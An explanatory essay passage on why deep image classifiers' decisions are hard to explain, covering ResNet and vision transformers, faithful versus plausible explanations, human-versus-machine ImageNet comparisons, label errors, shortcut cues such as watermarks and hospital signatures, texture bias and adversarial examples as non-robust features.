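# Why the decisions of deep image classifiers are hard to explain

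## What an image classifier computes and what there is to explain

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each label in a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Deep networks now label photographs about as accurately as trained people do. Engineers used to define by hand the properties of an image that a classifier should measure, but nobody wrote down the properties that a deep network uses, so it is hard to say why a network gave a photograph a particular label.

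### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph of an elephant as a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes the usual format, in which each pixel of a greyscale picture holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour picture stacks three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. Many classifiers take images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the colour photograph becomes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values, each a single number such as the red intensity of one pixel.

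Software usually prepares these numbers first. In the recipe documented for PyTorch's *resnet50*, a ready-made classifier in a widely used programming library, the software shrinks the photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side, cuts a 224 × 224 square from the centre, and rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1. It then subtracts a fixed average for each colour and divides by a fixed spread, so a red intensity of 200 becomes roughly 1.31. The network receives nothing from outside the central square, so the tip of the trunk might be missing.

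The classifier here is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its basic operation is to multiply some numbers by weights, add up the products, and replace the result with zero if it is negative. Without that last step, which is nonlinear, the whole network would be equivalent to one big weighted sum. The first layer has 64 filters. Each filter covers a window of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights, and it moves across the image two pixels at a time, producing a 112 × 112 grid of responses. Together the 64 grids hold 802,816 numbers, over five times as many as the image itself, and computing them takes about 118 million multiplications.

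Later layers do the same to the responses of earlier ones. The grids shrink and their number grows, until the last of these layers outputs 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 numbers. The network averages each grid to a single number. A final layer then computes 1,000 weighted sums of those 2,048 numbers, one for each label in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which He and colleagues trained the network.

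The 1,000 sums are the scores, also known as logits. They can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of label $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the thousand results add up to 1. The documentation for Keras, another programming library, includes an elephant photograph with probabilities of 0.827 for "Indian elephant", 0.112 for "tusker" and 0.061 for "African elephant". The probabilities of the other 997 labels total about 0.00014.

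Only differences between scores matter in this formula, because $p_i / p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$. The printed probabilities imply that "Indian elephant" scored about 2.0 higher than "tusker". The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that any rise in one probability lowers the others, since all the terms share a denominator. The probability of "Indian elephant" can therefore go up because something in the picture lowered the score of "tusker", even if the score of "Indian elephant" did not change, so an explanation of a label's probability must also account for the other labels.

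### Two kinds of network

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes how each neuron (a unit that computes a weighted sum) in such a network applies the same localized filter to its own part of the input. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner therefore also responds to one in the bottom right. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern is the same pattern wherever it appears. Each number in an early layer depends on a small patch of the photograph. The patches are larger in deeper layers because every layer combines neighbouring responses from the layer before.

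A vision transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network. The version in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which for a 224 × 224 image makes 196 patches of 768 input values each. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) by taking weighted sums of its values, then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. In every layer, self-attention updates each patch's vector with a mixture of the vectors of all the patches, in proportions that the network computes for each image. Opposite corners of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer on. One extra vector, which belongs to no patch, collects information from the patches, and the network computes the final scores from it. Because the network has to learn even which patches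 are next to each other, it needs a lot of training data. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, without strong extra constraints, the transformers scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks on several benchmarks.

### How training sets the weights

Both kinds of network begin with weights that are useless for the task. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a *Nature* review of deep learning, compare the weights to knobs that define the function from input to output. The training procedure shows the network a photograph with a known label $y$ and computes an error, usually the cross-entropy, which for one image is $-\log p_y$. For the elephant photograph, the error is 0.19 if the label is "Indian elephant" and 2.80 if it is "African elephant". The procedure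 then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next photographs. This loop takes four lines in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Training by He and colleagues ran for up to 600,000 rounds of 256 images each, about 120 passes through 1.28 million photographs.

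The error formula depends only on the probability of the right label, so it has no term for trunks or ears. A network computes many properties of an image, called features, such as edges, textures and parts of objects. Training keeps whatever features reduce the error. It does not single out one set of features, since *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that many different settings of a deep network's weights give highly accurate predictions. Training finds one of these settings, and a second run from a different random start will generally end at another.

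### The puzzle

Anyone can print ResNet-50's 25,557,032 weights, along with every intermediate result for the elephant photograph (about 11.1 million numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k*) and the roughly four billion multiplications that connect them. The printout would be a complete account of the decision, and repeating the arithmetic would reproduce the 0.827. But it would not help a person who wanted to know why the network classified the photograph as "Indian elephant".

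Suppose this person asks only about the last layer, and only about the gap of 2.0 between "Indian elephant" and "tusker". An exact answer exists:

$$z_{\text{Indian}} - z_{\text{tusker}} = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} (w_{\text{Indian},j} - w_{\text{tusker},j})\,a_j + (b_{\text{Indian}} - b_{\text{tusker}})$$

The $w$ are the final layer's weights, the $b$ are constants, and $a_j$ is the average response of the $j$-th filter in the previous layer. There are 2,048 terms, and each depends on a quantity that nobody has a word for. Replacing any $a_j$ with the numbers it was computed from makes the answer longer but no clearer.

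In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code, and that people understand those lines. After training, researchers have every weight and can run any experiment they like, but apart from pointing to the weights, they "cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". Lillicrap and Kording argue that people understand something only when they have a compact description of it. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Most of the compression methods they survey cannot reduce a network trained on ImageNet to fewer than around 100,000 numbers, and the compressed networks are no more readable than the originals. They suspect that this is because the world itself is complex. What people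 know about balloons (rubber or foil, often in the hands of children or clowns) does not follow from any short rule, and a network that recognises balloons has to store something similar.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) agrees that knowing the activity of thousands of units explains little, but still aims for a compressed set of steps that people can follow. It considers a method useful once further experiments confirm its findings. Lillicrap and Kording do not rule out such a set of steps either. Their argument applies only to a description that could do the network's whole job, for all images and all 1,000 labels. A question about one elephant image could have a short, true answer even if the network as a whole has no short description.

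### What a person may be asking

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, consider an explanation good if it answers why the network classified a particular input the way it did. Most methods that address this question about a single decision run after training and separately from the classifier, and their outputs are called local post-hoc explanations. A common format is the attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the label.

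Asking why the network chose "Indian elephant" over "tusker" is a different question. Grey skin and a trunk may well have raised the scores of both labels. If so, they help explain why the network chose one of the elephant labels, but they don't explain the gap of 2.0. Methods built to answer this kind of question search for a counterfactual, a version of the image with as few changes as possible that gets another label.

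An engineer may instead want to know what the classifier relies on in general, for instance whether dry grass in the background counts towards "African elephant" across thousands of pictures. Explanations of single images do not simply add up to an answer, since the classifier may rely on the grass in some photographs and on the ears in others. For the same reason, knowing that it often relies on grass does not show whether it did so in a particular photograph.

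Explanations could also help people decide whether to use a classifier. Suppose a wildlife service wants to run one on night-time pictures from automatic cameras. Accuracy on held-out test photographs is a fair estimate of future accuracy as long as the new images come from the same source as the old ones. Applying a result to data from a different source requires strong assumptions about how the two sources are related, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*. If the wildlife service knew which features the classifier relies on, it could check whether they are still visible in the dark. Chockler and Halpern expect explanations to be useful in this way, and note that an explanation that makes no sense may point to a fault in the system. An explanation that makes sense is weaker evidence that the system has no serious fault, because it may not describe what the classifier did.

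The word "understand" is also confusing, because people use it both for the machine's grasp of the image and for their own grasp of the machine. *Understanding understanding* (2020) describes a deep network that seems to "understand" its problem from examples, while the people around it can read every parameter but can only speculate about what it does. Either kind of understanding can exist without the other. Anyone can understand a rule that answers "elephant" whenever a picture is mostly grey, but the rule has no grasp of elephants. A network might also track exactly the anatomical differences between Indian and African elephants while its owners have no idea that it does. People easily mistake evidence about one kind of understanding for evidence about the other, especially when an explanation mentions the things a person would have mentioned.

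### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out two terms for explanations of language-processing software, and both are now standard for images as well. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be one without the other. A second program might look at the elephant photograph and write "because it has a trunk and small ears". The sentence may be true of the elephant and convince a zoologist, but the program never examined the classifier, and it would have written the same words if the classifier had relied on the colour of the grass. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) classes the output of image-captioning methods as plausible but unfaithful.

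In an example from *CAuSE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining classifiers in words, the explanation that fits human expectations is that the picture contains black clouds. The *CAuSE* method's explanation suggests that the model may have relied on the photograph being black and white, and it scores lower on agreement with human-written reasons. A reader would probably prefer the explanation about clouds, but someone checking whether the model works needs to know if it relied on the photograph being black and white.

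How much this matters depends on how people use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to distrust it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human-written reasons for the correct label has the same flaw, and it fails completely when the model is wrong, since a mistaken label needs an explanation as much as a correct one does. They don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that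 people can understand is an approximation that loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input, than keep showing by counterexample that each new method falls short.

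## What it means that classifiers match people on ImageNet

The claim that deep networks label photographs about as accurately as trained people is based largely on one collection of photographs, ImageNet, and on seven people who learned to label them. Two took part in a comparison in 2014, and the other five in a more careful one that ended in 2020.

### The benchmark

The full ImageNet collection holds about 14 million photographs under 21,841 headings, but "ImageNet" usually means the smaller part used in an annual competition that began in 2010. ResNet-50 was trained on 1.28 million photographs from this part. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes another 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers kept secret. The 1,000 labels include "restaurant", "letter opener" and about 120 breeds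 of dog.

The organisers collected the photographs by typing each label into image search engines. They then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed what the label named. A photograph found by searching for "desk" therefore has the label "desk", even if a laptop and a coffee mug are just as easy to see.

Top-1 error is the share of test images on which the classifier's highest-scoring label differs from the recorded one. The competition mostly used top-5 error, which allows five guesses per image:

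$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j \le 5} d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, $C_i$ is the recorded label of image $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the classifier's $j$-th guess. The distance $d$ is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 if it does not, so one correct guess among the five makes the error for that image 0. The extra guesses let a classifier name other objects in the picture without losing points. ResNet-50's answer to the elephant photograph would pass the top-5 test if the recorded label was "Indian elephant", "tusker" or "African elephant", but it would pass the top-1 test only if the label was "Indian elephant".

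The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, with the largest drop in 2012, when a deep network first won.

### One annotator's score

To measure how well people do on the same task, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the 1,000 labels, each with 13 example photographs, and let a person choose five. People without practice found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which labels existed. The first of two annotators therefore practised on 500 images before labelling 1,500 test images, and missed the recorded label on 5.1% of them. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, missed it on 6.8% of the same images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images and then missed the recorded label on 12.0% of 258 test images, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. In almost half of the second annotator's errors, the annotator had not noticed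 that the right label was on the list.

The 5.1% error rate that later papers cite as human performance is one person's score, and the other person tested had an error rate more than twice as high.

The first annotator and GoogLeNet mostly failed on different images. Of the 1,500 images, both got 30 wrong, only the network got 72 wrong, and only the person got 46 wrong. Fine distinctions between breeds and species caused 37% of the person's errors but 7% of the network's. Another 24% of the person's errors came from not knowing that a label existed. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on the stem of a flower, caused 21% of the network's errors and none of the person's. Colour filters on the photograph caused another 13% of the network's errors, and drawings, statues and plush toys about 6%. Both had trouble with pictures that contained many objects and no indication of which one the label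 referred to.

Early in 2015, the team that would introduce ResNet-50 later that year beat the human annotator's top-5 error of 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports an error of 4.94% from six combined networks and calls this the first result to surpass human performance on the task. The team's best single network had an error of 5.71%. The combined networks beat the annotator by only 0.16 percentage points, and the human figure is uncertain by about one point in either direction because it comes from a sample of 1,500 images, so it is safer to read the result as a tie with one person.

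"Delving Deep into Rectifiers" (He et al., 2015) states that its ImageNet result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. The system had no top-5 errors on 113 of the 1,000 labels, and it could identify a komondor, which most people would only recognise as a dog. But it missed "letter opener" on 49% of the pictures with that label and "spotlight" on 38%.

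### Five labellers and a better measure

Top-1 and top-5 error both depend on the single label recorded for each photograph. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph labeled "picket fence" that has a groom and a gown in the foreground. Top-1 error counts "gown" as a mistake. The elephant photograph may have the same problem. ImageNet defines a tusker as any animal with visible tusks, so "Indian elephant" and "tusker" are both right if the tusks are visible. Top-5 error, by contrast, is too lenient. ImageNet has five labels for turtles, so a classifier that cannot tell turtles apart can list all five for every turtle photograph and never be marked wrong.

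Three of the researchers therefore reviewed every label that any of 72 networks had given to 40,683 photographs, 182,597 in all, and marked each as right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one right label. From this work they built a measure called multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches any of the right labels. For the typical network, top-1 accuracy was 8.9 percentage points lower than multi-label accuracy, and top-5 accuracy was 7.4 points higher.

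Then five people trained for the full task. They practised on terriers, monkeys and stingrays, consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience, and wrote a 400-page labelling guide. Each of them labelled 2,000 photographs, at a median of 26 seconds per image. Half the photographs came from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by closely following the original procedure. All five were authors of the study, and three had already seen the photographs while reviewing labels. Those three took a six-month break before training, and the two who had not seen the photographs (D and E) did at least as well as most of the others.

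The table gives the multi-label accuracies, in per cent, that Shankar and colleagues measured. FixRes, the best network in the study, was trained on a billion Instagram photographs as well as on ImageNet.

| | ImageNet, all labels | ImageNetV2, all labels | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
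| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Across all ImageNet labels, FixRes ranks in the middle of the five human labellers in accuracy. On the 590 labels for inanimate objects, every labeller was more accurate than FixRes. The labellers did worse on animals, especially dogs. All five misclassified the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks misclassified the same 27 photographs, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two photographs were in both sets.

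FixRes scored 5.9 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, and ResNet-50 scored 8.4 points lower, while no labeller's overall accuracy changed by more than one point. Even the weakest labeller did better than FixRes on ImageNetV2. The five labellers also scored 3 to 9 points above the networks of 2015, so by this measure the claims made that year were about five years premature.

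### Networks pass the best labeller

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) studied a vision transformer with three billion weights and a multi-label accuracy of 96.3%. As a panel of five, they reviewed all 676 of its apparent mistakes and decided that in 298 cases the model's answer was right or debatable, or the recorded label was at fault. Some of these decisions took research. For example, the panel accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car after recognising a bridge in the background, working out the city, and looking up what its taxis look like.

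That left 378 mistakes and an accuracy of 97.9%. The panel rated about 40% of the mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the labels would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the network labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. In 14% of all 378 mistakes, the network seemed to rely on the surroundings. For example, it gave the label "desktop computer" to a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer.

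Vasudevan and colleagues also used the corrected labels to rescore the best of the five labellers from 2020. On the same 1,000 photographs, the labeller reached 97.4%, the transformer 97.8%, and a second network, Greedy Soups, 98.6%. The labeller still led Greedy Soups on objects, 99.0% to 98.8%, but in a sample of this size the difference is about one photograph.

Human-level accuracy on this test has since become fairly common. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, measured the multi-label accuracy of several hundred networks from a public library. They counted 111 networks, or 30%, within the confidence interval of the human scores and 4, or 1%, above it, all from a family called EVA. (They also argue that the most accurate networks use visual strategies less and less like those of people.)

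### Errors in the answer key

All of these scores are calculated as if the labels were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. In the newest relabelling of the validation set, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the photographs deserved several labels, and 3.8% showed nothing on ImageNet's list. The difference in error rates is probably due largely to how hard the checkers looked. For example, the new annotators traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled the snake as a sidewinder.

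Wrong labels can lower a good classifier's score, but they can also raise it if the classifier has learned the errors. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models on an earlier relabelling of 31,250 photographs. EVA-02, from the family that had passed the human range, scored 90% with both the old and the new labels. GPT-4o, a general model that takes text and images, rose from 76% with the old labels to 82% with the new ones.

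EVA-02's score stayed steady, but the new labels changed whether many of its answers counted as correct. The annotators had replaced the original label with others on 2,972 of the photographs. The published percentages imply that EVA-02 answered with the rejected label on about 1,800 of these, or 61%, and GPT-4o on about 1,130, or 38%. Some of these answers are natural confusions between things that look alike, and in some cases the new annotators may be wrong. But EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet photographs whose labels came from much the same process, and the gap between the two models suggests that part of its score comes from reproducing that process's labelling patterns.

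ImageNet also has separate labels for "laptop" and "notebook computer". A classifier that picks the recorded label from such a pair more often than chance must be using some regularity in how the dataset was built. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that more accurate networks exploit such biases. But when they sorted the errors of 962 networks by type, the share of severe, unexplained errors fell as top-1 accuracy rose, so top-1 accuracy, though flawed, still tracks a real improvement.

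Using harder photographs does not remove the problem. ImageNet-Hard is a test set of images that a group of earlier classifiers got wrong no matter how the images were cropped. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), between 36% and 44% of its images have a wrong label. This is unsurprising, since every classifier is likely to be marked wrong on an image whose label is wrong.

### Easy questions in late 2026

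*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) uses questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It tests general models rather than ImageNet classifiers, which could not read the questions. It therefore doesn't change the ImageNet comparison, but it is a good measure of how well the best current systems see.

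The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. A group was kept only if at least three of four people had solved its first question and some model had got each variant wrong during development. This selection could have filled the test with faulty questions, as happened with ImageNet-Hard, so the groups were also audited and 115 were thrown out. In a later check of the wrong answers, only about 3% looked defensible.

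The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average for the same five fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four variants right on four tries each. Failures can be concentrated in a single variant. In one set of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

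Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). Another AI model assigned these causes, and a second one put the visual share at 72%. Extra reasoning helped little on visual questions. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its score by only 3 points on these questions, compared with 42 points on mathematical and symbolic ones.

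These numbers do not mean that people outperform the models overall. Individual people answered 90.8% of the first questions correctly, which is below the single-try scores of the best models, and nobody tested whether a person would be right sixteen times in a row. The 73% also describes questions chosen because models had failed on them, more than half of which included an image. Comparing scores by type of question is more informative. Across the original pool, people did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematical ones (76%). The models had the opposite order on the questions that remained, with 98% on mathematics and 83% on vision.

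### What an accuracy figure can establish

Multi-label accuracy, the fairest of the measures above, has a simple formula:

$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \in L_i\right]$$

The $x_i$ are the test images, $L_i$ is the set of right labels for image $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier's answer $f(x_i)$ is in that set and 0 otherwise. The formula uses nothing about the classifier except its answers. A program that stored a right label for each of the 50,000 validation photographs, and looked them up by their exact pixels, would score 100% on that set without being able to recognise anything in a new photograph. Keeping the test labels secret prevents this, but very different methods can still produce equal scores. FixRes and labeller D scored 95.5% and 95.7% on ImageNet but were 5.2 points apart on ImageNetV2. They must have been doing something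 different on ImageNet too, a difference that could not be seen from their accuracy on the thousand ImageNet photographs.

The ImageNet results show that, on photographs gathered in one particular way, many networks agree with carefully checked labels about as often as a trained person does. They don't show how the networks reached their answers, because any other method that gave the same answers would have the same accuracy. A network that correctly labels an Indian elephant may have used the ears, the wrinkled skin or the grass behind the animal, and its score would be the same in each case.

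## Correct labels reached for reasons people do not share

Researchers can tell equally accurate classifiers apart by changing only one cue in a photograph and checking whether the label changes. These tests have shown that correct labels often depend on something other than the object. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training and test data but is not what people mean by the label.

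### A horse classifier that relied on a tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on it. One was a deep network. The other was an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, which measures local patterns of edges with formulas that people wrote, summarises them in a long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum. The deep network was clearly better overall, but on horses the two had almost the same average precision, 81.6 and 80.5. (Average precision is 100 when every photograph of a horse scores higher than every photograph without one.)

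The team then made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a label's score among the neurons of the last layer, then the layer before, and so on down to the pixels. For the deep network, most of the score went to the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, most of the score on some photographs went to the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag.

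About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that a program collected the dataset from Flickr and that the horse pictures were especially likely to have a watermark. Nobody noticed this for almost a decade. The test photographs had the tags too, so testing could not reveal whether a classifier relied on them.

Heatmaps can mislead, so the results of editing the pictures are more convincing evidence. When the team cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's label changed from car to horse.

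So the classifier that relied on the tag was not a deep network, and hand-crafted features do not prevent shortcuts. But the deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the software padded other images by repeating their border pixels, which in aeroplane photographs were usually plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed a lot when the team padded the images differently. Aeroplanes were its second-best category, with an average precision of 88.1.

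The team missed the padding when they looked through heatmaps by hand, but found it with a program that groups all of a category's heatmaps by similarity. With the same program, they found that the Fisher vector classifier based the label "horse" on four different cues: a horse with a rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and the hurdles of a show-jumping course.

### A pneumonia detector that could recognise the hospital

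In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained deep networks on chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

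Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

The combined figure can be higher than the other two because it also compares patients from different hospitals. In the combined test set, about nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten without it came from the NIH. Anyone who knew the hospital could therefore rank most pairs correctly without looking at the lungs. A rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

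A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had black and white reversed.

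A network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use it to predict pneumonia. To test this, Zech and colleagues put together five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and the sets differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
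|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on images from the same two hospitals. They did no better on images from Indiana, and probably did worse, though Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and each AUC there is uncertain by almost 0.1. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue.

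The networks had also learned something about pneumonia. The one with the AUC of 0.931 still reached 0.815 in Indiana, about the same as its AUC on Mount Sinai's images alone. But a hospital that bought it because of the 0.931 would have overestimated how well it would perform.

### Texture against shape

Tags and scanners are unrelated to the object, but a network can also rely on a property of the object itself that differs from the one people use. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

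They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four ImageNet networks had classified correctly. Software that transfers the style of one picture to another then produced 1,280 mixed images. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that cut short any further visual processing, and clicked on one of 16 categories. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks classified the same images, and the measure was

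$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that matched the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ those that matched the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a probability of 63.9% for "Indian elephant". For a close-up of elephant skin with no animal shape at all, the probability was 81.4%.

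The formula leaves out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. There were many of these because some of the mixed images were hard for both people and networks. But the gap between 95.9% and 22.1% is too large for this omission to explain easily. Geirhos and colleagues had also tested silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people on them. That result is harder to interpret because networks tend to do badly on any kind of picture missing from their training.

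Much of the preference for texture comes from the training data, because a network can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture. BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50, can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects, yet its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 70.0%. Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on these images, BagNet-9 reached 10.0% and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The ResNet-50's shape bias was 81% after this training, up from 22% after training on the original ImageNet.

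That network was less accurate on normal photographs, with a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% compared with 92.9% for the standard version. A ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of image and then again on normal ones reached 93.3%. So the same design can learn to rely on texture or on shape, and training for ImageNet accuracy does little to favor shape.

Later networks seem to depend less on texture. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that vision transformers rely on it less than convolutional networks do. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that transformers make errors more like people's, and that the gap between people and networks on distorted images is shrinking.

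### Patterns that people cannot see

Some of the cues classifiers use are too faint for people to notice, unlike a texture or a tag. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people overlook the difference, yet a classifier gives the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the change often alters something that does predict the label, although many researchers had treated these examples as malfunctions.

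Their definitions use the simplest case, with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an opponent has made the most harmful change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, such as all changes too small to see:

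$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful, but its agreement with the label disappears or reverses under such changes. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful.

In their main experiment, the researchers built a training set that looked mislabelled. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another label at random, say "cat". They then changed the pixels very slightly until a standard network classified the photograph as a cat, and stored it with that label. To a person it was still plainly a dog. They repeated this for every photograph in the original training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

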